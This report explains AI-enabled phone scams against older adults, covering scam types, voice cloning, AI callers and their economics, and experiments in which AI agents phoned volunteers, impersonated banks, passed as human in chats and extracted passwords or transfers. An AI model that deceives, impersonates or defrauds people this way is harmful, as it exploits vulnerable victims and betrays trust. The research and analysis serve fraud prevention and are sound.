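# AI-Enabled Phone Scams and Older Adults: Methods, Victims and Countermeasures

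## What is AI-enabled phone fraud?

Phone fraud is fraud in which a criminal deceives the victim during a telephone call. Security specialists also call it vishing, short for voice phishing. The fraud is AI-enabled when the criminal uses artificial intelligence for part of the work, such as imitating a relative's voice, drafting what the caller will say or carrying on the conversation. Most of the underlying scams are older than the technology, and many criminals still run them without it.

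US federal fraud statistics count everyone aged 60 or over as an older adult. People in that age group told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that they lost $3 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*. Much fraud now takes place online, but the telephone still plays a large part. In the FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025), 41% of older adults who reported losing $10,000 or more to business or government impersonators in 2024 said the first contact was a phone call, compared with 15% for an online advertisement or pop-up and 13% for an email. Even when the scam began online, the scammers aimed to get the victim on the phone.

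### The main scams

In a family emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The best-known form is the grandparent scam. The FTC (2018) found that in about 70% of family emergency scam reports from people aged 70 and over, the caller posed as a grandchild, usually a grandson. The caller usually claimed to be in jail or to have been in a car accident.

Impersonation scams depend on the authority of an institution. The caller may claim to be a bank employee reporting suspicious activity on an account, an Amazon employee asking about a purchase the victim never made, or a government officer warning that criminals have used the victim's Social Security number for drug smuggling or money laundering. Some callers pose as FTC staff, and a few use the names of real employees.

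In a tech support scam, the victim often makes the call. A fake security alert, apparently from Microsoft or Apple, appears on the victim's computer with a number to call. The person who answers says that hackers have broken into the victim's accounts. Criminals also combine stories. For example, a fake Microsoft technician transfers the victim to a fake FTC official for help with an identity theft that never happened.

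In a prize scam, the caller tells the target they have won a lottery or sweepstakes and asks for a fee or tax payment before releasing the money.

Scams that use threats are more likely to involve phone calls than scams that promise rewards. BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) draws on more than 146,000 reports that people and businesses in the United States and Canada submitted to a public website. The institute classified most scam types as either threats, such as family emergency, tech support and government impersonation scams, or rewards, such as prize and investment scams. Phone calls were the contact method in 51% of the threat reports and 13% of the reward reports. Among people who lost money, the median loss was $241 for threats and $84 for rewards. The FTC reported in December 2025 that older adults were much more likely than younger adults to report losing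 money to tech support, prize and government impersonation scams.

### The stages of a call

These scams follow roughly the same course. The criminal chooses a target, opens the call, builds fear or trust, keeps the victim away from other people and takes payment.

Scammers may do research to choose a target. According to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, the caller may know the victim's name, address and family details from social media or from a relative's hacked email account. Sometimes the caller guesses instead, for example by saying "it's me," waiting for a reply such as "Steve, is that you?" and then pretending to be Steve.

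Criminals can make a false number appear on the display when they call, a trick known as spoofing, and they can rent it as a service. In July 2026 UK authorities charged five people over Russian Coms, a platform that criminals had used since 2020 to make more than 1.8 million scam calls to about 170,000 people. According to SC Media's *5 charged in UK investigation into Russian Coms scam platform* (2026), users paid £1,200 to £1,400 for six months of access, which included encrypted calls and voice-changing. Users often displayed a bank's real number, then told the victim to protect their savings by moving them to an account that the criminals controlled.

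The crisis frightens the victim, and a second voice, perhaps that of a supposed lawyer, police officer or doctor, makes the story seem official and offers a way out. In bank and government impersonation scams, victims believe they are rescuing their own money, so they don't apply their usual caution about paying strangers. The FTC found that losses in these cases are often "limited only by their available funds".

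Scammers isolate victims from calmer people who might doubt the story. The supposed grandchild begs the grandparent not to tell the parents, and the supposed lawyer says that a court has imposed a "gag order". Keeping the victim on the line for a long time also isolates them, because they cannot ring a daughter or a friend to check.

Criminals prefer payment methods that are hard to reverse. Among older adults who lost $10,000 or more to business or government impersonators in 2024, 33% paid in cryptocurrency, 20% by bank transfer and 16% in cash. Many of the cryptocurrency payments went through Bitcoin ATMs, machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency. When losses exceeded $100,000, bank transfer was the most common method, and about 21% of reports mentioned gold, which some victims handed to a courier at the door.

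### Family emergency scams before AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has received reports of the grandparent scam since 2008, according to an FBI warning in East County Magazine's *The Grandparent Scam* (2012). IC3's *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (2014) describes nearly every stage above: the desperate relative, the plea for secrecy, the fake attorney or embassy official, the spoofed number and the bail money sent by wire.

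A prosecution in San Diego gives a well-documented example. From November 2019 to October 2020, members of a criminal network called older Americans and told them that a grandchild was in legal trouble and needed money for bail or for the medical bills of car accident victims. Other members collected cash in person, recruited couriers and laundered the proceeds. The Justice Department's *Two Defendants Sentenced for Participating in Nationwide Grandparent Scam* (2022) reports that the network took more than $2 million from over 70 victims. By November 2022, six of the eight defendants had pleaded guilty, and one had received a 108-month sentence.

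The callers isolated one victim with a gag order and a cover story. After her first payment, they told her that her granddaughter needed another $42,000 or would face manslaughter charges. If anyone asked where the money was going, she was to say she was investing it in property. The following week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First sentencing handed down for scam targeting elderly people* (2022), they demanded $57,000 more, claiming that she and her granddaughter had broken the gag order.

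These callers had to pass for someone whose voice the victim knew. The FTC's 2018 analysis describes callers who said they sounded odd because they had broken their nose in an accident, or who sobbed too hard for the victim to judge their voice. People aged 70 and over who sent cash to such callers reported a median loss of $9,000.

The method also scaled up without AI. US prosecutors allege that call centres in and around Montreal took more than $21 million from older people in over 40 states between 2021 and June 2024. According to the indictment, as summarised in the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), some defendants posed as the grandchild and others as the attorney, and a fake bail bondsman collected the money from the victim's home. The announcement does not mention cloned voices. The defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

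### Three uses of AI

News stories about "AI scam calls" often don't distinguish between cloned voices, software that helps a human caller, and software that makes the call.

A voice clone is synthetic speech made from a recording of a person to sound like them. A human criminal still runs the scam and either plays the clone over the phone or speaks through it. In March 2023, the FTC warned the public that a short clip from the internet was enough to clone a voice, MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023) reported. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes the case of Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida. She heard what seemed to be her daughter, crying after a car accident and in legal trouble, and gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier. WSLS's *Consumer Reports* (2026) covered a case in which a man told a California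 mother that a cartel had kidnapped her daughter and wanted $20,000. The man did the bargaining himself, and the mother heard her daughter's apparent voice, pleading for help, for only a few seconds after he had made the demand.

Police have also linked voice cloning to organised fraud. In September 2026 Greek police arrested two members of a gang that, according to ENIKOS's *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026), cloned the voices of victims' relatives and made more than €1 million. That total includes thefts as well as frauds, so it does not show how much the gang made from voice cloning.

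A victim of a good voice clone would say the caller "sounded just like her", but a frightened person can also mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's. In the cases the FTC analysed in 2018, callers passed as grandchildren by sobbing or by blaming an injury for their odd voice. Without a recording of the call or evidence seized from the criminals, it is hard to tell from a victim's account whether the voice was cloned.

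The second use leaves little trace for victims to notice. A criminal can use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and hold a conversation, to draft scripts, suggest replies or translate. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated a reply generator called Editone. The operator loads a profile of the victim and an invented persona, and the software drafts responses for the operator to send. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), which relays press reports of the talk, adds that translation software lets workers who speak one or two languages pursue victims in another. Many of those workers are trafficked people in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. Huber stressed that the tools do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". The BBB Institute points out that people who report scams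 are often unsure whether AI was involved.

An AI caller is software that combines speech recognition, an LLM and synthetic speech to hold a phone conversation by itself. A robocall, by contrast, plays a recording and cannot answer questions. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, describes bots that have kept fraudsters busy through 2.5 million fake conversations, using technology that banks and telecom firms have adopted. This defensive use is not evidence of how often criminals use AI callers against older people. In the Brightwell and California cases, human criminals ran the scam.

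### Exposure, susceptibility and expected loss

Claims that older people are "more vulnerable" to phone fraud can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. *Exposure* is how often fraudsters contact a person. *Engagement* is staying in the conversation or giving information once contacted. *Susceptibility* is the chance that a person who is contacted engages or pays. The *victimisation rate* is the share of a population that loses money to fraud in a given period. *Vulnerability* is a person's overall risk of harm, which includes exposure, susceptibility and the amount they could lose.

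A study of victims alone can describe them, but estimating anyone's chance of becoming a victim also requires data on people who were targeted but lost no money. FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams*, for instance, surveyed 1,408 people who had reported a scam and separated victims, who lost money, from targets, who did not.

A simple formula connects the terms:

**expected loss per person = chance of being contacted × chance of engaging if contacted × chance of paying if engaged × average amount paid**

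Each chance is conditional on the step before it, so the chances can be multiplied. The product of the first three factors is the victimisation rate, and the product of the second and third is susceptibility to paying. The last factor is the mean loss among people who pay. If people receive several scam calls a year, the average number of calls replaces the chance of being contacted, and the other factors apply to each call.

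The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe two imaginary groups over one year.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being contacted | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of engaging if contacted | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of paying if engaged | 25% | 25% |
| Victimisation rate | 3% | 2% |
| Average amount paid | $500 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per person | $15 | $40 |

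Group B is half as susceptible as group A, with 2.5% of those contacted paying, compared with 5%. It also has fewer victims per 100,000 people, 2,000 compared with 3,000. But it loses $4 million per 100,000 people, compared with group A's $1.5 million, because its members have more to lose and more criminals call them. Someone who looked only at the victimisation rate would send help to group A, and someone who looked only at total losses might wrongly conclude that people in group B are easier to fool.

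The two groups also need different remedies. A warning that halved engagement in group B would cut that group's expected loss to $20, still above group A's, while a limit that held the average payment to $500 would cut group B's expected loss to $10.

The nearest published equivalent is the BBB Institute's risk index, which ranks types of scam by multiplying exposure (a scam's share of all reports), susceptibility (the share of its reports that include a loss) and median loss. In 2025, online purchase scams made up 28.4% of reports, and 89.3% of those reports included a loss. Investment scams made up only 1.4% of reports, and 77.4% of those included a loss, but they scored three times as high on the index because their median loss was $5,000, compared with $68 for online purchase scams. Because the index uses only reported scams, it leaves out people who hang up and don't report the call,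 so it cannot give the chance that a person who answers the phone will pay.

The three uses of AI would act on different factors. A clone of a relative's voice could make people more likely to engage and pay, but mainly in scams where the victim knows the voice, since few people would recognize their bank clerk's voice anyway. Translation can make the same caller persuasive in another language and expose people the caller could not previously have approached. An AI caller would mainly increase exposure, because a criminal no longer needs a worker for every conversation. If group B received an average of four calls per person each year, and people responded to each call as the table assumes, the group's expected loss would rise from $40 to $200 even if no call became more convincing.

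## How are voice cloning and language models used in a scam call?

Criminals can use voice cloning to imitate someone's voice and a language model to write what the caller says. They can also use just one of these, for example by having a cloned voice speak a script that a person wrote or by reading out a script from a language model. An AI caller needs both a language model and a synthetic voice, but the voice doesn't have to copy a real person's.

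### Making a voice clone

The classic voice cloning system runs three neural networks one after another. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system built at Google, and the Senate Aging Committee still explained cloning with the same three parts in 2026.

The speaker encoder takes a recording and returns 256 numbers that describe the voice, whatever the person happens to be saying. Engineers call this list an embedding. Jia and colleagues trained the encoder on 36 million short clips from 18,000 people, with the goal of telling whether two clips came from the same speaker. Training moved one person's embeddings closer together and different people's further apart. To compare two embeddings, a and b, the system multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

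**similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₅₆b₂₅₆**

Because every embedding has the same overall length, the score is 1 for a perfect match and lower for voices that differ.

The synthesis network receives the embedding and the text to be spoken. It converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each pitch over time. The same sentence gives a different chart for each embedding, such as one with a lower pitch for a deep voice. The vocoder then turns the chart into a sound wave, without receiving the embedding, because the spectrogram already contains the traits of the voice.

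A few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice because the system has already learned from thousands of other people how voices vary. When Jia and colleagues trained the encoder on the voices of only 1,200 people, listeners rated the clones' likeness to the real speaker at 2.23 out of 5. With 18,000 people, the rating rose to 3.03.

These early clones were rough. On clean recordings, clones made from about five seconds of audio scored 3.28 for likeness, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person and 2.25 for recordings of two different people of the same gender. The clones kept a speaker's gender and pitch but lost some personal habits of rhythm, and sometimes the accent. Software could also tell them apart from the real person, because a clone's embedding was nearly always closer to other clones of that person than to the person's real voice.

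*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Microsoft system that has no separate speaker encoder and works more like an LLM. It compresses speech into codes, 600 for each second of audio, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. Given those codes and the text to be spoken, the model predicts the codes that would plausibly follow, much as an LLM continues a paragraph in the style of its opening. A decoder turns the new codes into sound.

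Wang and colleagues found that this method copies the room's echo and the speaker's emotion from the sample, as well as the voice. A clone made from a cheerful holiday video would therefore tend to sound cheerful, which would be a problem for a scammer who needs the voice to sound terrified.

### The three-second claim

The claim that criminals need only three seconds of audio comes from two 2023 sources, one of them the Microsoft paper. Wang and colleagues took three-second samples from 40 people reading audiobooks in English, whose voices were not in the training data, and asked native speakers to rate how closely the clones resembled the original voices. The clones scored 4.38 out of 5, against 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for the best earlier system. On a second set of recordings, with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 and the real recordings 4.29. Words sometimes came out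 unclear, missing or repeated, and longer samples gave a closer match. The raters were strangers comparing clips, so the test doesn't show whether a speaker's family would mistake the clone for the speaker on the phone.

The more widely quoted source is *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), by the security company McAfee. The company used a free online tool to copy one researcher's voice from three to four seconds of audio, with an estimated "85% match". Its own staff made that estimate by judging likeness, pace and natural details such as breathing, so the figure is not the share of listeners the clone would fool.

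McAfee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, summarised the test as "just three seconds of audio required to clone a person's voice", without saying that the number came from one voice. Axios' *Generative AI is making voice scams easier to believe* (2023) repeated the number with the same omission. In AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026), Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Pindrop, said that scammers needed 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and need three seconds now. But Jia and colleagues had already made recognisable clones from five seconds of audio in 2018. The bigger change since then has been in how good a clone from a short sample sounds.

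Recent measurements put the minimum recording needed for a useful voice clone at a few seconds. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reports that likeness to the speaker fell sharply with samples under two seconds and stopped improving at about four. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of likeness rose from 3.87 with two seconds of audio to 4.03 with eight, a small gain given a margin of error of about 0.1 on each score. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found no consistent effect of length and concluded that a clean, natural, continuous recording matters more.

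Three seconds of audio is a fair lower limit for cloning a voice under good conditions, and many people have far more than that online. In McAfee's survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries, 53% said they shared recordings of their voice at least once a week. McAfee's researchers also found that people who spoke with an unusual pace or rhythm were harder to copy.

### How an AI caller holds a conversation

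A cloned voice cannot hold a conversation by itself. A criminal who has prepared the cloned voice's lines in advance must make a new recording to answer an unexpected question, and McAfee points out that this can cause an unnatural pause.

An AI caller produces its answers during the call. Each time the person speaks, speech recognition software turns their words into text, a separate detector estimates when they have finished, an LLM writes a reply based on its instructions and the conversation so far, and speech synthesis software reads the reply aloud. Engineers call this a pipeline or cascade. According to *DuplexCascade* (2026), most voice agents in use still work this way.

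Each stage adds delay, and people are used to quick replies. Across ten languages, the most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds, because listeners plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Pipelines have been much slower. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company's earlier voice mode took an average of 2.8 or 5.4 seconds to reply, depending on the LLM. The LLM also received only a transcript, without tone of voice or background noise.

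Interruptions cause more trouble. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector that reacts too early cuts the person off, while one that reacts too late delays the reply. People also say "uh-huh" or "ok" while the other person is talking, without meaning to take over, and a simple detector can mistake this for an answer. A frightened grandparent who keeps interrupting with questions would be hard for such a system to handle.

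Models that process speech directly remove some of these stages. OpenAI's first one, in 2024, replied in 0.32 seconds on average but still needed a detector to signal when to start. The company's 2026 model needs no separate detector because it is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It passes harder questions to a larger LLM in the background. Other developers have reached similar speeds. *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) reports a model that replied after 0.43 seconds on average and stopped talking within about 0.37 seconds of an interruption.

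Developers took those measurements themselves, and the person on the other end of the call waits longer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested two pipelines and OpenAI's full-duplex model on a legitimate task, haggling over freight rates. A program played the same recorded lines to each system in telephone-quality audio, over 77 calls per system, and timed the replies from the listener's side.

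| | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 | Direct speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Error rate, all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate, amounts of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls in which a stray "ok" led to a recorded agreement | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | none |

The direct model was hardly faster than the better pipeline, and the difference could be due to chance. It began its answer about 0.8 seconds after the speaker finished, but sending the audio to OpenAI's service and back took nearly 1.4 seconds more. Looking something up during the call added about a second in all three systems. Popoca Moran and colleagues ran the test without the telephone network, used recordings of a single speaker and left every system on its default settings, so other set-ups could perform better or worse.

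The direct model was better at understanding amounts and coping with interruptions. Both matter in a scam call, because the conversation leads to a request for a sum of money and a nervous victim may talk over the caller. A delay of two or three seconds before every answer would probably seem odd from a grandson, but less odd from a bank employee who is supposedly looking up an account.

### What automation changes for a criminal

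The clearest change is in the cost of a conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists a price for businesses of $0.05 a minute for the voice part of the system, with the LLM behind it and the phone line costing extra. At that price, the voice costs $0.50 for a ten-minute call and $0.025 for a call in which the person hangs up after 30 seconds. Criminals may use other tools and pay other prices, so these figures are only a rough guide to their costs.

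A scam call breaks even when the money it brings in, on average, equals what it costs:

**break-even chance of payment = cost per call ÷ average amount paid**

The FTC found that people aged 70 and over who sent cash in family emergency scams lost a median of $9,000. If a ten-minute AI call costs $0.50, a criminal who takes $9,000 from each victim breaks even when one call in 18,000 succeeds. If a human caller costs $5 for the same ten minutes (an invented figure), one call in 1,800 has to succeed. Cheaper calls therefore make it worthwhile to ring people who are very unlikely to pay.

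The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting and laundering the money. Networks like the one in San Diego need people for this work, which the calling software does not do. If those people take half of each payment, the break-even rate in the example doubles to one call in 9,000. Unless victims pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, collection also limits how far a gang can grow, because a group with four couriers gains little from making a thousand calls at once.

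Software can hold as many phone conversations at once as the computers and phone lines allow, while a person can hold only one. Criminals already have ways to get the lines. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, which summarises Europol's 2026 assessment of online crime, describes SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards and that fraudsters use to make thousands of calls. SIM boxes work equally well for human callers and recorded messages, so their use alone doesn't indicate that AI is involved.

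Language has been a barrier for call centres that target people in other countries. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* describes a model that translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13. A cloned voice can also speak a language other than the one in the sample. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, this lowered the similarity score by only about 0.05. Accents are also less of an obstacle than they were in 2018. McAfee's researchers reproduced American, British, Indian and Australian accents in 2023, and OpenAI has since added more ready-made accents and dialects for its voice agents.

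For most impostors, a fluent voice with the right accent is more useful than a copy of a particular person's voice. A Microsoft study cited in AARP's article found that AARP's fraud helpline received about 20,400 reports of business and government impersonation in 2025, and 700 of family impersonation.

LLMs also make it easier to tailor a story to its target. Callers were already using family details from social media, but someone had to find those details and work them into a script. The best figures on automating that work come from email. The Senate Aging Committee cites research in which 54% of people clicked on personalised emails that AI had produced without human help, compared with 12% for generic emails. Emails by human experts also had a 54% click rate. Clicking on a link commits a person to much less than handing cash to a courier, so the result may not carry over to calls.

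Automation also lets scammers be more patient with their targets. An hour-long call takes an hour of someone's work at a human call centre, while the voice for an automated call would cost $3 at OpenAI's price. Software can be as polite on its four-hundredth call of the day as on its first, and it can ring back a hesitant target every afternoon for a week. Defensive bots have succeeded at wasting fraudsters' time, which leaves little doubt that software can sustain this kind of call.

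### What criminal groups are known to use

Police agencies have described the market for AI tools more fully than their use in phone calls. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), warned that voice cloning "amplifies the threat" of fraud and extortion. Its 2026 assessment, according to ASIS International, says that developers build or adapt LLMs to work without the usual safeguards and can sell access on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. The Senate Aging Committee puts the price of one such service at $200 a month or $1,700 a year. The European's *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime* reports that INTERPOL has also found dark-web sellers of voice and face cloning tools that need only seconds of material. These sellers presumably have customers, but it is hard to estimate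 from this how many calls to older people include a cloned voice.

INTERPOL (2026) says that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods", but that figure covers fraud in general, so it is a poor guide to phone scams alone. The agency also warned that "agentic AI", software that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one, can plan and run complete fraud campaigns. That warning describes what the technology can do and doesn't show how many gangs use it this way.

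Evidence about particular groups is more useful but scarcer. The Greek arrests involved cloned voices, and the reports from scam compounds involved translation and written replies, so neither is evidence of AI callers.

Balasubramaniyan gave the most specific account of AI callers replacing people. He told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years, and that in 2024 AI-generated voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 workers. If he is right, at least one criminal group found automated calls good enough to use routinely. But his account covers only one call centre, and Pindrop has a commercial interest in the threat. AARP also spoke to a 65-year-old man who had a 30-minute phone interview for a fake job with what he took to be a bot. He realised it was a scam before handing over his bank details.

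Large operations still use human callers. In July 2026 the European Commission's *International investigation supported by Europol and Eurojust dismantles online fraud criminal network* (2026) described several call centres in Tirana, Albania, that had caused at least €50 million in losses and closely resembled legitimate businesses. Compounds that rely on trafficked workers pay almost nothing for callers, so they save very little by replacing them with software.

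## How well do AI callers deceive people in experiments?

Researchers cannot steal participants' savings, so every experiment on AI callers leaves out part of a real scam. In some, volunteers play a role and give away invented information. Others use recordings, emails or text chats instead of live calls, and count a click or a small donation instead of a large payment. The more closely an experiment resembles a real scam call, the more its results apply to older people who receive one.

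### Can software complete a scam?

In 2024 it was still uncertain whether software could complete a scam call. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o control of a web browser and tested it on five scams from a list that the Texas attorney general publishes.

The agent had to talk to the victim and operate a website during the same call. In the bank transfer scam, it claimed to have noticed unusual activity on the victim's account and asked for the username and password. It then logged in to Bank of America's real website, asked for the security code the bank had sent the victim, and transferred money out. This took 26 actions on the website and about three minutes. Several actions failed, and the agent retried them.

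Fang and colleagues ran each scam five times, and nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. The agent stole a Gmail login in three of five attempts. It completed the Instagram and cryptocurrency scams twice each, and the bank transfer and fake tax-office scams once each. Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate of any single scam precisely, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%.

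A successful attempt cost less than $0.75 on average in AI service fees. The bank transfer was the most expensive, at $2.51, mainly because the model had to process the bank's long web pages. These figures exclude the cost of failed attempts.

The researchers played the victims themselves, as credulous people who soon handed over their details. The 36% figure therefore measures how often the software completed the scam once the victim believed the story. It doesn't measure how often people would believe such a caller.

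Many of the failures happened because the agent misheard something, such as a username or password. Speech systems have improved since then. The direct speech model in the freight-call test misheard few words, so mishearing would probably cause fewer failures with a newer agent.

### Calls to volunteers

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, which tested persuasion. The researchers built an AI caller from commercial services: a phone line, speech recognition, an OpenAI language model and ready-made synthetic voices. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and asked each to play a secretary at an invented company.

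Each secretary had a page of company information, some of it public and some confidential, and took three calls. Two of the callers were innocent, such as a courier who needed the company's address. The other posed as a business partner, an IT specialist or a personnel officer, and tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number. The participants did not know that software was making the calls or that one caller meant harm.

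In total, 124 participants (52%) gave up the confidential information. The rate depended heavily on the instructions, which Figueiredo and colleagues made stricter for each successive group of 60 people.

| What the instructions told the secretary | Gave up the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
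| Be careful, because phone fraudsters have already attacked the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The groups took part one after another, so differences between the volunteers could explain some of the decline. Still, a third of the people in the last group gave up the information even though they had been warned about exactly this kind of call.

The caller obtained the chief executive's number most often, from 49 of 80 people, and the password least often, from 35 of 80. Of the 116 people who did not give the information, 61 refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or suggesting an email to the company's general address. The software then ended the call.

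When Figueiredo and colleagues revealed that software had made the calls, 82% of participants said they had suspected it at once or after a few exchanges. They may have overstated this, since they already knew the answer. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people classified short scam recordings as human or AI and were right only 37.5% of the time. But if even two-thirds of the 82% remembered correctly, some people must have given confidential information to a caller they suspected was AI. This is plausible because banks and delivery companies also use automated callers.

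The 52% is hard to apply to real life because participants were playing a role. A secretary's job is to help callers, and participants lost nothing by reading out an invented number, so they may have shared it more readily than they would their own bank details. But they had all agreed in advance to take part in studies that might deceive them, which may have made them more suspicious. In addition, 95% rated their technology skills as competent or better.

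Figueiredo and colleagues did not compare the AI with human callers because, they explain, they could not spare people to make hundreds of calls by hand. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the AI did better or worse than a practised fraudster would have. It did better if the fraudster would have got the information from 40% of the same secretaries, but was a poor substitute if the figure would have been 70%.

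Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often, and they suggest that extra time helps people notice the deception. But the software ended each call once the deception had succeeded, which is a simpler explanation for why successful calls were shorter. They averaged 92 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for all fraudulent calls.

An attempt cost $0.39 on average. To get the cost of a success, the researchers divided this by the success rate:

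**$0.39 ÷ 0.77 ≈ $0.50 without a warning, and $0.39 ÷ 0.33 ≈ $1.16 with the strongest warning**

The synthetic voice made up 72% of the cost. At OpenAI's 2026 price of $0.05 a minute, the voice for a 109-second call would cost about $0.09, so these estimates are probably too high for a caller built today. People also complained about slow replies, and the caller often interrupted them while they were spelling out a password or a number. Developers have since reduced these faults, and newer speech models handle interruptions better, so a current system would probably do at least as well on the same test.

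### AI compared with human scammers

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared AI callers with human scammers in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They gave 4,100 US adults either a recording or a transcript of a scam scenario produced with leading voice models, and interviewed 12 people. The AI callers did about as well as the human ones, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study on the web forum LessWrong. The caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else, whether people thought they were hearing a human or an AI. The researchers also estimated that several of the models could already make voice phishing profitable.

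This is the most direct comparison between AI and human phone scammers, and its sample is 17 times as large as the one Figueiredo and colleagues used. But the participants only listened to a call or read one. They could not interrupt or ask questions, and the caller could not adapt to them or keep them on the line for an hour. Compliance here presumably means what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do in a panic.

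Experiments using text have allowed longer conversations with an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which a criminal befriends or romances someone online, then steers them into a fake investment. They told 22 volunteers, aged from 18 to over 65, that they would be chatting with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that used two commercial LLMs and was instructed to pass as human. It added typing errors, waited a few minutes before replying and went offline at night.

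At the end of the week, the volunteers reported significantly more trust overall in the AI than in the human partner. They had also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% of volunteers complied, compared with 18% when the human asked.

Those percentages correspond to 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers. Each volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many agreed to only one. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be about 3%. If two of the four obeyed only the human, that probability would be about 11%.

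The two requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were not criminals, and Gressel and colleagues point out that they lacked real scammers' months of practice and the desperation of workers held captive by gangs.

The result is still worrying, because patience and attentiveness are useful to a fraudster and easy for an AI to sustain. One volunteer described the AI as "a very good listener". But the agent succeeded in a medium where a reply can take several minutes, while on the phone a pause of two or three seconds is noticeable. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending money. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed said their bosses hand victims to senior specialists when it is time to take the money,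 a stage the experiment did not test.

### Persuading people to part with money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether an AI could get people to give away money, though only in small amounts and for an honest purpose. Participants had a text conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, without learning which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject. The 18 fundraisers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Their company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

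Among the 2,888 participants, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

This experiment is large, has a strong human comparison and measures what people did with money that was theirs to keep. It is weaker as evidence about fraud because the stakes were small. Someone giving 21 pence to a children's charity has little reason to be suspicious, while a scammer has to overcome the suspicion of a grandparent being asked for $9,000. The AI also used facts about what donations achieve, while a family emergency scam relies on fear and secrecy. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. That would not matter to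 most phone scammers, who need the victim to believe them for only a few hours.

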